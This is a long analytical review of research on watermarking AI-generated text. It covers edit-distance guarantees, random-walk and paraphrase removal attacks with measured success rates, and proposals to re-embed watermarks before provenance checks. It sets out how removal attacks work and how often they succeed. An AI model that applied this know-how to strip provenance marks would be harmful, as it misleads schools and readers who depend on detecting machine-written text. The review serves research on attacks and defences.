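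Golowich and Moitra solved this problem in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) by making each symbol also record its position in the code. Their watermark tolerates a constant fraction of edits, even when an adversary chooses them. But the symbols must come from a large alphabet, so the model needs many options for every word. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, call this requirement unrealistic because ordinary text has only about one bit of entropy per word, the same as a coin toss.

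Christ and colleagues' watermark needs far less. If the text has an average entropy of α per token, the watermark tolerates a share of edits on the order of α⁷, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the detection key, although the proof that the watermark is undetectable without the key rests on a new, unproven conjecture. The guarantee shrinks quickly for predictable text, since halving the entropy cuts the tolerated share by a factor of about 128. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains that if only a small part of a text is unpredictable, an attacker can concentrate all the edits there, so a constant fraction of the whole output must have enough entropy.

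Some watermarks are guaranteed to survive only a smaller fraction of edits as the text gets longer. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents binary codes that anyone can use to embed a watermark, but only the key holder can detect it. These codes tolerate on the order of n^(1−c) edits in a string of n bits, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, they tolerate about 100 edits in 10,000 bits (1%), but only about 1,000 in a million (0.1%).

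All of these guarantees hold only up to a maximum edit distance. Christ and colleagues consider only restricted attackers, such as those who make a limited number of edits, and cite the impossibility result of Zhang and colleagues as the reason. Kuditipudi and colleagues accept that a user can escape detection by rewriting the text from scratch or having another model do it, but argue that a watermark succeeds if removing it takes about as much effort as producing the text without the watermarked model. That goal is sensible when the alternative is writing an essay by hand, but it offers much less protection when the alternative is a free model that runs on a laptop.

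### Why a quality check removes the limit

The number of edits a watermark can survive is a useful measure of its robustness as long as edits damage the text. Randomly replacing half of the words in an essay turns it into nonsense, so if the watermark survives until then, the essay becomes useless before the watermark is removed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase by an unwatermarked model can involve many edits and still keep the meaning. An oracle-based attack can also make many edits without ruining the text, because the quality oracle rejects the changes that do damage and the remaining changes can add up to any distance from the original.

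Kirchenbauer et al. and Zhang et al. both used a version of T5 to replace short spans of green-list text, so their results are useful to compare. Kirchenbauer et al. limited the share of the text that the attack could replace. With a 10% limit, the attack barely affected the detector. With a 30% limit, it removed the watermark more effectively, but the text became much less predictable to a language model, which suggests worse writing. Zhang et al. added a quality check and set no limit on the number of changes. In their successful attacks, the average z-score fell from 6.24 to 1.63.

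In a simple model of such an attack, each accepted step replaces one random token of a green-list text, and every token has acceptable alternatives. A text of T tokens that starts with 75% green tokens then falls to an average z-score of 4 after about (T/4) × ln(T/64) accepted steps, which is 57 steps for 200 tokens and 505 for 800. A text four times as long therefore takes about nine times as many steps. The extra work may matter, especially if the quality oracle is slow or expensive, but the attack still succeeds eventually.

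Real prose is harder to attack, because many tokens have no acceptable alternative until something around them changes. This slows the random walk and may leave parts of the text untouched. The remaining protection comes from the structure of the text and the strictness of the quality oracle, not from a guarantee about edit distance.

### Watermarks tied to meaning or to whole sentences

How much a watermark gains from being tied to meaning depends on what the detector uses as evidence. In SIR, the meaning of the preceding text determines the green list, but the detector still counts green words. A good paraphrase barely changes the lists, but every green word it replaces is lost as evidence. At best, SIR therefore behaves like a fixed list and loses evidence in proportion to r. SemStamp's detector uses the meaning of each sentence, so a perfect paraphrase would leave all the evidence in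 place.

Carmona and colleagues measured how much of a detector's advantage over guessing, in terms of AUC, survives various edits. They applied each edit to 200 marked and 200 unmarked texts. After one pass through DIPPER, a model trained to paraphrase, the schemes kept the following shares of their signal on OPT-1.3B:

| Scheme | What determines the key | Signal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing (fixed list) | 92% |
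| KGW, one-token context | Previous token | 82% |
| SIR | Meaning of the preceding text | 76% |
| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 62% |
| SemStamp | Meaning of the sentence | 54% |
| SynthID | Previous few tokens | 43% |
| KGW, longer context | Previous few tokens | 21% |

The schemes tied to meaning or grammar did better than those that depend on several preceding tokens, the type that companies now use. They did worse than the two simplest schemes, but an attacker can forge both of those more than 90% of the time. SemStamp's detector also has to know where each sentence begins and ends, so an edit that hid the sentence boundaries erased its signal completely without changing the words.

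KeyedLex is more robust than SemStamp mainly because its detector does not rely on the key. It checks every sentence against all the green lists, of which there are only four. When Carmona and colleagues took the key from the words of the previous sentence and had the detector ignore it, the scheme still kept 58% of its signal under DIPPER, compared with 62% for the full version. Grammar therefore adds little protection against an ordinary paraphrase. The surviving signal comes mostly from words the paraphraser did not change.

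*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports much worse results for SIR. The tests used a larger open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and the texts were conclusions of academic papers. At a false positive rate of 1%, SIR's detector caught 98% of unedited texts, 30–40% after DIPPER and none after translation into French and back. Unigram's detector still caught 88–98% after DIPPER.

Different models and texts may explain part of the disagreement, but the choice of measure also matters. If a detector starts out perfect and keeps 76% of its advantage over guessing, its AUC is 0.88. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, this detector would catch only about 25% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. A school that can accept very few false accusations would therefore lose most of the detector's benefit, even though about three quarters of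 its advantage remains when measured by AUC.

None of these tests lets the attacker change what the text says, but in the run that Zhang and colleagues traced, the facts of the news story changed and GPT-4 still rated it as equally good. A watermark in the meaning of sentences has no special protection against such changes. Suppose the key allows a quarter of all regions of meaning, and a marked text has 20 sentences, all in allowed regions. An unmarked text of the same length would have about five sentences in allowed regions. Once every sentence in the marked text has drifted to an unrelated region, it will also have about five.

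Changing the meaning of a text this way probably takes longer than replacing words. Swapping one town for another may leave a sentence in the same region of meaning, so the attacker may have to change what happens in the story to remove the watermark. Tying a watermark to meaning can therefore slow the attack, and it protects best against an attacker who needs to keep the content the same.

### Comparisons between attacks

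In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between the random walk and ordinary rewriting. They tested six watermarks on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 100 prompts from each of three datasets, and collected 26,096 attacked texts. Each detector had a target false positive rate of 1%. An attack succeeded if the detector flagged the original but not the new text, and Prometheus, a model trained to grade writing, gave the new text at least 3 out of 5.

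The table averages the results over the three models for C4, a collection of web text. UW and DIP are schemes that preserve the model's probabilities. The second column comes from the runs with a single rewrite, and detection rates in the other runs differ slightly.

| Scheme | Detected before attack | Success, one rewrite by a language model | Success, DIPPER | Success, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
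| KGW | 96% | 69% | 65% | 33% |
| Unigram | 81% | 63% | 51% | 28% |
| SIR | 72% | 55% | 39% | 29% |
| UW | 87% | 78% | 74% | 45% |
| DIP | 79% | 70% | 59% | 37% |
| SynthID | 97% | 82% | 65% | 44% |

On average, one rewrite by a general language model succeeded 69% of the time, DIPPER 59% and the walk 36%. The walk, which has the impossibility theorem behind it, was about half as successful as the single rewrite. SIR looks strongest in the table partly because its detector missed more of the texts before any attack, and an attack cannot succeed on a text that was never flagged. DIPPER removed the watermark from about 65% of the flagged SIR texts and 80% of the flagged KGW texts, so tying the key to meaning helped modestly.

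The walk scored low more because its texts failed the quality test than because the watermark survived. By the published rates, about 66% of all texts went from flagged to unflagged after the walk, but nearly half of these failed the quality test. Among texts that went from flagged to unflagged after a single rewrite, only about 7% failed it. The walk had its own quality check at every step, so either that check passed bad changes or Prometheus applied a different standard.

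Li and colleagues also limited the walk to 200 proposals and a target of 40 accepted changes, each to a span of six tokens. The theorem has no such limit on the number of edits. In a 200-token green-list text, 40 random spans of that size would leave about 24% of the signal, for a z-score of around 1.7. That is usually enough to get below the 2.33 threshold for a 1% false positive rate, but the walk is still far from having mixed. The results are therefore good evidence of what a short, low-compute version of the attack achieves, but much weaker evidence about a long one with a better judge.

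Repeated rewriting is another attack with no limit on edits. *Chainwash* (Ameen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,605 watermarked texts of about 300 tokens from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which fills in the words of a text in arbitrary order. Four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters rewrote each text up to five times in a row, in one of five styles. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector flagged 87.9% of the originals. After one rewrite, it flagged 14–41%, depending on the model and style. After five, the average for each model was in the low teens, and the most effective combination of model and style reduced the detection rate to 4.86%, about the rate at which the detector would flag unmarked text.

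The first rewrite removed most of the watermark signal. The share of green tokens fell from 37.4% to 28.2%, against the 25% expected by chance, and four more rewrites only brought it down to 26.7%. On average, about 14% of the original surplus remained. This is far too little to detect in a single text of 300 tokens, and reaching a z-score of 4 would take a collection of about 10,000 tokens. Some of the remaining surplus may not come from the watermark, since the rewriting models could happen to favour words that are green under this key.

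Any watermark signal that really remains after paraphrasing probably comes partly from the need to keep the meaning. A paraphraser has to keep names, figures and technical terms, and some of these will be green. After five rewrites, the texts were still close in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.86, where 1 is identical. Removal was also least successful for news summaries, where the source material determines many of the words, and most successful for open-ended questions. An attacker who can change the facts does not have to keep such words, so a long random walk could in principle remove signal that even repeated paraphrasing leaves behind.

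Researchers who focus on evasion, such as Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) in *Vaporizer*, generally report that an attacker can remove current watermarks with moderate effort, although success rates vary widely between schemes.

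## The case that removal usually fails in practice

In *Sandcastles in the Storm* (ACL 2025), Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested long random walks and reached a much more favourable conclusion about watermarks. The walks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time, or 10.5% after human reviewers ruled out texts that had become worse. The researchers also tested the theorem's two main assumptions separately. They argue that real text mixes too slowly, and that language models judge quality too poorly, for the attack to work as the theorem implies.

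The success rates are good evidence that a simple version of the attack is unreliable. The argument about mixing is weaker, because a walk can remove a watermark long before mixing.

### Three watermarks and seven ways to change a text

Harel-Canada and colleagues generated the watermarked texts with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model Meta released in 2024. They gave it 30 prompts for 500-word stories, essays and news articles. Some prompts left almost everything open, while others specified the characters, the setting and most of the plot. The model answered each prompt three times under each of three watermarks, producing 270 texts.

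The three watermarks were SIR, Adaptive, and KGW in a version whose lists depend on several preceding tokens. Adaptive mainly marks positions where the model has a real choice of words, and like SIR it uses the meaning of the preceding text. An attack counted as successful if it brought a text's score to within two standard deviations of the average for unmarked text, a threshold with a false positive rate of about 2.3%.

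The researchers compared seven perturbation oracles:

| Method | What one step changes | Steps | Proposals accepted | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | One random token | 1,000 | 80% | 0.10 |
| Uncertain word | One token where many others would fit | 1,000 | 82% | 0.28 |
| Span | Six tokens in a row | 250 | 67% | 0.77 |
| Sentence | One sentence | 150 | 74% | 0.94 |
| DIPPER | Several passages at once | 100 | 36% | 213 |
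| One-step rewrite | The whole document | 100 | 42% | 30 |
| Two-step rewrite | One sentence, then the rest to match | 100 | 54% | 35 |

Zhang and colleagues used the span method in their own experiment. They also suggested, but did not try, a second "harmonization" phase that adjusts the rest of the text after each change. The two-step rewrite works in much the same way. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, did the rewriting in the sentence method and in the one-step and two-step rewrites.

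Computing time is not much of an obstacle to the sentence method, which had the highest average success rate of the seven. It takes less than two and a half minutes to run 150 steps, plus the time for the quality checks. DIPPER is much slower. At 213 seconds a step, 100 steps take nearly six hours for a single text, and few people would wait that long for a school essay.

### Tracing a text back to its source

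Nobody can compute g, the eigenvalue that governs the speed of mixing, for real prose, because the matrix of step probabilities has a row for every possible text. Harel-Canada and colleagues instead tested whether the walk had lost all connection with its starting point. They took two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and ran the attack on one of them. A language model then read A, B and the altered text, and had to identify which answer the altered text came from. If the walk had fully mixed, the model could do no better than chance.

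The researchers ran 4,555 of these tests, covering 57,650 texts sampled along the walks. The judge passed a test only if it named the right source for every sampled text, both with A shown first and with B shown first. Llama-3.1-70B passed all but 53 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 49 of those, and o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, resolved the last four. Every failure came from the judge changing its answer when A and B swapped places.

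This result shows that the walk is far from fully mixed. Suppose that, from either starting point, the walk ends within a distance ε of its stationary distribution, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The two distributions of the final text are then at most 2ε apart, so even the best possible judge can name the right source with a probability of at most 1/2 + ε. If a judge is nearly always right, ε must be close to 1/2 or higher, but the theorem requires it to be close to 0.

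A harder version of the test, in an appendix to *Sandcastles in the Storm*, gave the sentence method 500 steps instead of 150 and used only the most detailed prompts, which produce very similar answers. Llama-3.1-70B failed 13 of the 54 tests and GPT-4o failed three of those 13, but o3-mini-high again resolved the remaining three.

One of the texts that GPT-4o couldn't match to its source, an essay on space exploration, shows why tracing is possible. After 108 sentence-level changes, hardly any of the original wording is left, but the essay still covers the same topics in the same order as its source: scientific knowledge, satellites and medical imaging, climate, and scarce resources. It also ends its section on resources with NASA's Artemis programme and the mining of helium-3 on the Moon, whereas the other candidate essay mentions Artemis only as an example of international cooperation.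 The researchers remark that a human reader would find this case trivial.

More steps of the same kind would probably not quickly make the text untraceable. A text of 650 words has roughly 30 sentences, so 150 random changes rewrite each sentence about five times on average and leave less than 1% of them untouched. The walk had already replaced nearly all the wording, but the text remained traceable because a reworded sentence usually still makes the same point in the same place.

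### Why a traceable text can still lose its watermark

Harel-Canada and colleagues correctly conclude from the tracing test that watermark removal cannot rely on a walk that has reached its stationary distribution, but this doesn't mean that the watermark survives. In their experiment, judges could trace every text, yet about a quarter of the texts lost the watermark. With the most successful combination of method and watermark, 74.7% of the texts lost it.

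Full mixing is enough to remove the watermark, but removal doesn't require it. To the earlier example with ten word slots, we can add a word that the attack never changes, the name of the city where the story is set. Text A is set in Paris and text B in Rome. After 66 accepted steps, the watermark is almost certainly gone, as before, but a judge can always tell from the city whether the text came from A or B. The walk never mixes, because no step leads from Paris to Rome.

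The attacker needs a final text that doesn't depend on the key. The theorem ensures this by making the final text independent of the whole starting text, which is a much stronger condition. Suppose instead that the walk can never change a text's topic or structure but thoroughly mixes the wording within them. If the key didn't influence the topic or structure, the final text is still independent of the key, and the detector flags it no more often than its false positive rate.

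In practice the key may also slightly influence the content, since a choice between two words early in a story can decide where the plot goes. But KGW and SIR count green words, so a plot that survives the attack adds little to their score once the words have been replaced. If the watermark is in the content itself, as SemStamp's is, much of its evidence may survive an attack that preserves the point of every sentence. The tracing test is therefore more promising for watermarks like SemStamp's than for any of the three that the researchers attacked.

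Slow mixing also weakens the theorem in a way that the ten-slot example can't fix. An attacker who knows nothing about the scheme can be sure of success only if the walk mixes fully. Otherwise, success depends on whether the watermark lies in the parts of the text that the walk changes, which has to be tested for each scheme.

### Islands of good text

The theorem also requires a path of good texts from any good text to any other. Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt that such paths always exist. Suppose *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers to a prompt asking for a story. To turn one into the other in small steps, the attack would have to pass through mixtures of the two. A mixture with half the characters of each would probably be incoherent, and a strict quality oracle would reject it. Some good texts may therefore have only bad texts between them. The researchers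 point out that human authors constantly pass through bad text as they write, since a half-finished sentence is not good writing.

They present this as a reasonable suspicion but did not measure it. It is plausible for whole plots, and it would explain why the attacked essays kept their structure. But an attacker who only wants to remove a watermark can stay on one island, just as the walk in the earlier example could stay among the essays for a proposal. An island protects the watermark only if it is so small that the wording can hardly vary, or if the key influenced which island the text ended up on.

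An attacker can also cross the gaps. Harel-Canada and colleagues mention letting the quality dip for a while and making larger changes that keep the text coherent. The attacker doesn't have to keep every intermediate version good, because people will read only the last one. The difficulty is restoring the quality afterwards, which may take a model that writes better than a small open one. An attacker who has such a model could just use it to write a new essay.

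### How well a model can judge an edit

Zhang and colleagues assume that a model able to write a good answer can also recognise one. To test this, Harel-Canada and colleagues took 100 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, had a model write watermarked answers and altered each answer up to 20 times. Several co-authors then compared altered texts with the originals without knowing which was which. In 795 comparisons, they preferred the original 441 times, saw no difference 341 times and preferred the altered text 13 times. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted the last two groups as "quality preserved".

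The researchers used 556 of these verdicts for training and tested the candidate oracles on the other 239. The best was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on the task, with an F1 score of 77.4. F1 combines precision (the share of approved edits that are really good) and recall (the share of good edits that the judge approves). The abstract reports this figure as accuracy, which is usually a different number, but here the two happen to coincide. The published precision and F1 fit a judge that approved 102 edits, 76 of them correctly, and rejected 137, 109 of them correctly, for 185 correct verdicts out of 239, or 77.4%. A judge that rejected every edit would have been right 56% of the time.

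For an attacker, however, approving a bad edit is much worse than rejecting a good one, because a bad edit degrades the text, while a rejection only means taking another second to try a different edit. The trained GPT-4o made both mistakes about equally often, and a quarter of the edits it approved were bad. Llama-3.1-70B without such training, when told that the second text was a modification of the first, had a lower F1 score of 66.9 but a precision of 84.6%, the highest of any judge in the study. It would slow the attack by rejecting many good edits, but it would approve fewer bad ones.

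The attacks in the study used neither of these judges. GPT-4o was too expensive for walks of hundreds of steps, so the researchers compared two models that they could run themselves, using 150 steps of the sentence method. Human readers found the quality preserved in 47.8% of the texts guided by InternLM, a reward model, and in 40.0% of those guided by a trained version of Llama. The researchers chose InternLM, although its precision in the earlier test was only 65.7%. They also allowed a text's score to deviate from the original's by up to 0.46 points. The average score fell from 0.35 before the attacks to 0.03 after them. The attacker in the theorem accepts no loss, so this looser rule may have caused some of the damage that human reviewers later found.

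Harel-Canada and colleagues argue that errors accumulate over a long walk. If 70.9% of a judge's approvals are right, the chance that ten approvals in a row are all right is 0.709¹⁰, or about 3%, and Zhang and colleagues ran walks of up to 200 steps. But this argument rests on the assumptions that errors are independent and that one bad approval spoils the text permanently. Harel-Canada and colleagues' own trial shows that the calculation is far too pessimistic. With InternLM's precision, it would give practically no chance of a good text after 150 steps, yet readers found almost half of the texts as good as the originals.

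Faults that the judge consistently misses are a more serious problem than its chance errors. An attacker can reduce chance errors by querying the judge several times, but faults of a kind it never detects will keep accumulating over the walk. Human reviewers' comments on the final texts suggest that this happened. They noticed that a barista had become a waitress, that a character's name changed from Evan to Emile halfway through, and that a climate summit took place in the year 2113. The theorem allows an attacker to rename a character, but a method that rewrites one sentence at a time will change the name in one sentence and not in the next.

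The researchers suggest that checking may be harder than writing for a language model. Models learn to produce plausible text, and their training data consists mostly of finished work, with few drafts that carry an editor's corrections. If this is the reason, more examples of edits should help. Training on the 556 rated edits did raise Llama-3.1-70B's average F1 score across two versions of the prompt from about 69 to 74, a notable gain from a very small dataset. An attacker could train a model the same way.

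Models that do well on general tests of judgement were not necessarily good at judging these edits. The reward model Skywork scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for such models, but its figures here match those of a judge that approved every edit. It was trained to tell good answers from bad ones, and apparently could not detect the smaller difference between a text and a slightly damaged copy.

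All of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and there is little published evidence on how well newer open-weight models judge small edits. *Reviser* (2026) includes a related measurement for a small open judge, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, which compared pairs of text continuations. When the order of the two texts was swapped, it chose the same text on only 76–84% of prompts, against 93–99% for OpenAI's Codex. If one text in each pair is better, a judge that changes its choice must be wrong in one of the two orders, so these figures cap its accuracy at 88–92%. Its actual accuracy could be lower, and the judge is built on a model from 2024. Harel-Canada and colleagues expect that cheap reasoning models could raise accuracy enough to sustain an attack. Their tracing test hints at this, since o3-mini-high settled every comparison that GPT-4o could not.

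### How often the attacks succeeded

The table gives each method's success rate at the end of the walk and, after the arrow, the rate adjusted for human review. The adjusted rate is the success rate multiplied by the share of reviewed texts that a reader found at least as good as the original.

| Method | Adaptive | Labelled SIR | Labelled KGW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0% → 0% | 57.9% → 2.9% | 20.0% → 4.0% |
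| Uncertain word | 0% → 0% | 27.5% → 0% | 0.6% → 0% |
| Span | 1.5% → 1.5% | 37.4% → 9.4% | 32.4% → 22.7% |
| Sentence | 19.2% → 7.7% | 74.7% → 48.6% | 56.5% → 19.8% |
| DIPPER | 45.2% → 18.1% | 46.1% → 13.8% | 44.4% → 17.8% |
| One-step rewrite | 1.2% → 1.2% | 14.0% → 12.9% | 8.5% → 4.3% |
| Two-step rewrite | 4.7% → 2.9% | 49.1% → 29.4% | 7.8% → 3.1% |

*Sandcastles in the Storm* probably swaps the labels SIR and KGW in its results. The results give average scores before the attack of 5.32 for SIR and 0.28 for KGW, but the paper's summary of the same texts gives the reverse. The summary is more likely to be right, because unmarked texts have a standard deviation of 1.05 on the scale with the 5.32 average, as expected of KGW's z-score. If so, the highest attack success rate, 74.7% for the sentence method, was against KGW, and both of the schemes that use meaning held up better than KGW's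 plain green list.

The averages of 26.1% and 10.5% give all 21 combinations equal weight, including methods that hardly ever work. A real attacker would not choose a method at random. An attacker who knew nothing about the watermark but always used the sentence method would have succeeded about 50% of the time before human review and 25% after it. These are better estimates of the threat, though they still mean that the attack usually fails when the text must also keep its quality.

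Adaptive held up best because it gives very similar scores to all unmarked texts, so its threshold can be close to their average. An attack has to remove 86% of the gap between marked and unmarked scores to get below that threshold, compared with 66% for the scheme that is probably KGW. The sentence method removed about 79% of the gap for Adaptive and 78% for KGW. The threshold gives Adaptive a real advantage, but checking one text took about four minutes, compared with 0.15 seconds for KGW, and the marked texts averaged 16 grammatical errors, against fewer than four in unmarked text from the same model. One text had more than 250 errors, mostly capital letters in the middle of words.

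The threshold used has a false positive rate of 2.3%, which would be too high for a school. At a stricter threshold of z = 4, many more attacks would succeed. For the scheme that is probably KGW, every attack method brought the average z-score below 4, to between 0.52 and 3.30. Marked texts averaged only 5.32 before the attack, although they were more than 600 words long.

### What the human review can support

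Harel-Canada and colleagues had ten volunteers, most with a background in science or engineering, compare 289 attacked texts with their originals. The volunteers reviewed at most 20 successful attacks for each combination of method and watermark, and some combinations had only one or two to review. They judged 117 of the texts (40%) to be at least as good as the originals.

Replacing single words did the most damage. Only 5 of those 61 texts passed, compared with 112 of 228, or 49%, for all the other methods. The one-step rewrite did best, with 20 of 28, but it rarely removed the watermark. The researchers see this as a dilemma for the attacker, who can make small changes that leave the watermark in place or riskier ones that spoil the text. The sentence method comes closest to avoiding this dilemma, since it removed the watermark most often on average and 28 of its 60 reviewed texts passed.

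The individual figures are very uncertain because they come from so few texts. The adjusted success rate of 48.6% is based on 20 texts, of which 13 passed. With a sample that small, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%, which would put the adjusted success rate between 30% and 63%.

The review also lacks a baseline comparison between pairs of untouched texts, which would have shown how much readers' taste affected the results. Readers often prefer one of two equally good texts for reasons of taste, and the attack counted as a failure whenever they preferred the original. If the two texts were equally good and readers never declared a tie, half of the attacked texts would fail by chance. The adjusted rates are therefore probably somewhat too low. The loss of quality is still real, because 60% of the texts failed even though ties counted in the attacker's favour.

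An attacker with access to the detector would have done better. When the researchers took the version of each text with the lowest detector score along the walk, instead of the last version, the average success rate rose from 26.1% to 36.4%. For the sentence method on the texts labelled KGW, it rose from 56.5% to 89.5%. Many texts' scores had thus fallen below the threshold and then risen back above it. If the walk had mixed, the scores would be below the threshold almost all the time, so the attacker would not need to know when to stop.

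This helps to explain why Zhang and colleagues, who used the detector to decide when to stop and averaged only over successful attacks, reported such different results. They also used GPT-4 to judge the final quality, whereas Harel-Canada and colleagues used people, who noticed changed names and impossible dates. The two experiments are compatible, because the first shows that the walk can remove a watermark without obvious damage, and the second shows how often it does so when the attacker cannot check the watermark along the way. Zhang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they had already conceded in their paper that a real quality oracle may be imperfect and that the attacker may have to accept some loss of quality.

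### Later tests of the random walk

Results from 2026 confirm that how often removal succeeds depends heavily on the watermark. *SLAM* (2026) presents a watermark based on linguistic structure and compares it with several existing schemes on Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. After a random walk, detection rates ranged from 5% for the weakest scheme to 100% for the strongest. The new watermark survived on both model sizes. Its designers had an interest in that outcome, but the result fits the tracing test, in which a text's structure outlasted nearly all of its wording.

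The walk also still lowers quality. In *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (2026), it did worse than the untouched watermarked model on both reasoning and open-ended writing. The researchers suspect that repeated rewriting by a second model makes the text unstable. They were promoting a rival attack, WASH, which combines several language models. WASH removed the watermark more effectively than the walk for four of the five schemes tested, and it improved quality while only about doubling the running time. With WASH, detection fell below 43% for all five schemes at a 5% false positive rate.

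A watermark that withstands the random walk may still fall to a different attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested only walks. Their one-step rewrite sounds like an ordinary paraphrase, but it removed the watermark in just 1–14% of cases, while Li and colleagues measured 69% for a single rewrite. The two studies used different models, thresholds and rewriting instructions, and a rewriter that stays close to the original phrasing will keep much of the watermark.

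## The case for re-embedding the watermark before provenance is checked

The proposal to re-embed relies on rewriting being able to add a watermark as well as remove one. Before the detector runs, a watermarking model rewrites the text again using the secret key. The detector then checks this new version, which carries the watermark at full strength.

The best argument for re-embedding the watermark applies the reasoning behind the impossibility theorem to the defender. Zhang and colleagues argue that any prompt with enough good answers to allow a watermark also has enough for an attacker to move from one to another. By the same logic, if an attacker can replace hundreds of phrases without making an essay worse, the essay has many acceptable wordings, and a watermarking model can use the key to choose among them. The defender's task also looks easier than the attacker's, because the defender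 needs only one rewrite, can check the result against the key, and acts last.

### Who re-embeds, and when

There are three versions of the proposal, which differ in who does the rewriting and what they already know about the text.

A checker, such as a service that screens essays for universities, could re-embed the watermark in every suspect text it receives. None of the original watermark has to survive, so even a fully mixed random walk would not help the attacker. No other version of the defence offers as much protection in principle, but one objection is that an essay the student really wrote would also come out watermarked.

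A more selective checker would re-embed only the texts that still have a residual signal. Suppose the detection threshold is a z-score of 4 and an attack has lowered an essay's score to 2.5. The checker treats that score as suspicious and rewrites the essay, which then scores well above 4. Ideally, this would turn a faint trace into a clear mark that better survives later edits, while leaving most human writing unchanged. It only works if attacks leave a trace detectable with the key. They often do, at least on average. The successful walks of Zhang and colleagues ended at a mean z-score of 1.63 for KGW, rather than 0. The traceability that *Sandcastles in the Storm* reports does not help here, because the judge needed the original text for comparison.

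A platform could also re-mark text that it already knows to be machine-generated. For example, a company's chatbot might write an answer that the company's translation tool then turns into French. Translation would normally destroy the watermark, but if the translating model applies the same one, the French version carries it too. Re-embedding only passes on what the platform already knows about the text's origin, because it has just generated the text, found an intact watermark on arrival or kept a record.

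This last version offers the least protection, but it does not require the watermark to do anything impossible. It protects against accidental loss of the watermark in ordinary processing. It does not stop a student who copies an answer from a chatbot, runs the attack on a laptop and submits the result, because nobody who handles the text after the attack knows its origin.

Companies already do something similar, but without checking the source. Anthropic explains that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, whereas a light proofread may leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected. This applies to any text a user pastes in, whoever wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that communications teams could add an AI watermark to press releases that people drafted by having Claude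 clean them up or translate them. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark cannot be used to tell "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". A platform would need separate evidence about the text it received to establish which happened.

"Regenerating the watermark" is another name for re-embedding it, but in research on images, "regeneration" usually means an attack. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, describes one such attack, which reduces an image to an embedding, adds random noise and reconstructs the image without its watermark. The survey also puts round-trip translation of a text, into another language and back, in this category.

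### Writing a watermark into an existing text

The usual way to re-embed a watermark is to have a language model rephrase the text while a program applies a watermarking scheme to the model's word choices. Researchers developed this method, called post-hoc watermarking, mostly for authors and publishers who want to mark their own work. *Waterfall* (2024) uses it to protect articles and code against plagiarism and unauthorised training. *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (2025) presents a variant that switches between two paraphrasing models with slightly different styles, sentence by sentence, to write a binary code, which a classifier reads with an AUC above 99.99%. In both cases, the person who adds the mark knows whose text it is.

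In late 2025, researchers compared several schemes for this purpose. They had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, rephrase 100 passages of about 200 tokens each from Dickens's novels, then measured the watermark's strength, how much of the meaning survived and how natural the new version sounded.

Under ordinary random sampling, Gumbel-max gave the best trade-off. It is one of the oldest and simplest schemes, based on a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Like SynthID, it preserves the model's probabilities. The program gives each candidate token a pseudorandom number r between 0 and 1, computes r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability, and chooses the token with the highest result. Suppose "overcast" has p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, while "grey" has p = 0.3 and r = 0.9. The results are 0.37 and 0.70, so the program writes "grey". Over many such choices, the program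 still chooses "overcast" 70% of the time.

The detector recomputes r for every token and adds up −ln(1 − r). In unmarked text, each token contributes 1 on average. In marked text, a token chosen from two equally likely options contributes 1.5 on average, and a token that was the only option still contributes 1. A marked text with 200 two-way choices would score about 300, whereas unmarked text would score about 200 with a standard deviation of 14.

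Identical answers under a fixed key are much less of a problem for rephrasing, where one version of each text is enough. Meta's *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) restores variety by using two keys. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its successor, *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), had a detection rate for 100-token answers 8 to 22 percentage points higher than TextSeal's. Those results are for newly written answers, but a rephrasing model could use the same schemes.

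Re-embedding also allows more computation than is practical in a live chatbot. The program can use beam search, which develops several drafts in parallel and keeps the most promising ones at each step. This improved quality at a given watermark strength for all four schemes the researchers tried it on, including the green list and SynthID. Gumbel-max cannot benefit because it allows only one choice at each step.

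Larger models kept the meaning better but left weaker watermarks, because they concentrate more of the probability on a few likely words at each step. Only small models gave competitive results when the watermark had to be strong. Better models may therefore make re-embedding harder, at least with these methods.

Automatic scores can make the rephrasing look more faithful than it is. In one Dickens passage, Scrooge has a very low fire, "nothing on such a bitter night", but in the rephrased version the flames burn "with a fierce intensity". The whole passage still got a similarity score of 0.925 out of 1. The watermark was not especially strong either. Its p-value, the chance that unmarked text would score as high, was 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, which would not meet a threshold equivalent to z = 4.

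Such errors matter more when users read the rewritten text. A checker can discard its rewritten copy after the test, so it can tolerate some damage. But a platform that re-marks a translation or news summary gives users the new version, where a changed fact is a serious fault.

When the model rephrased a long text of 4,000 tokens in one go, it began to summarise, and the output was only 70% as long as the original. Rephrasing it in pieces of 500 tokens, with earlier pieces as context, raised this to 86% and gave a far stronger watermark. These figures are averages over only five excerpts.

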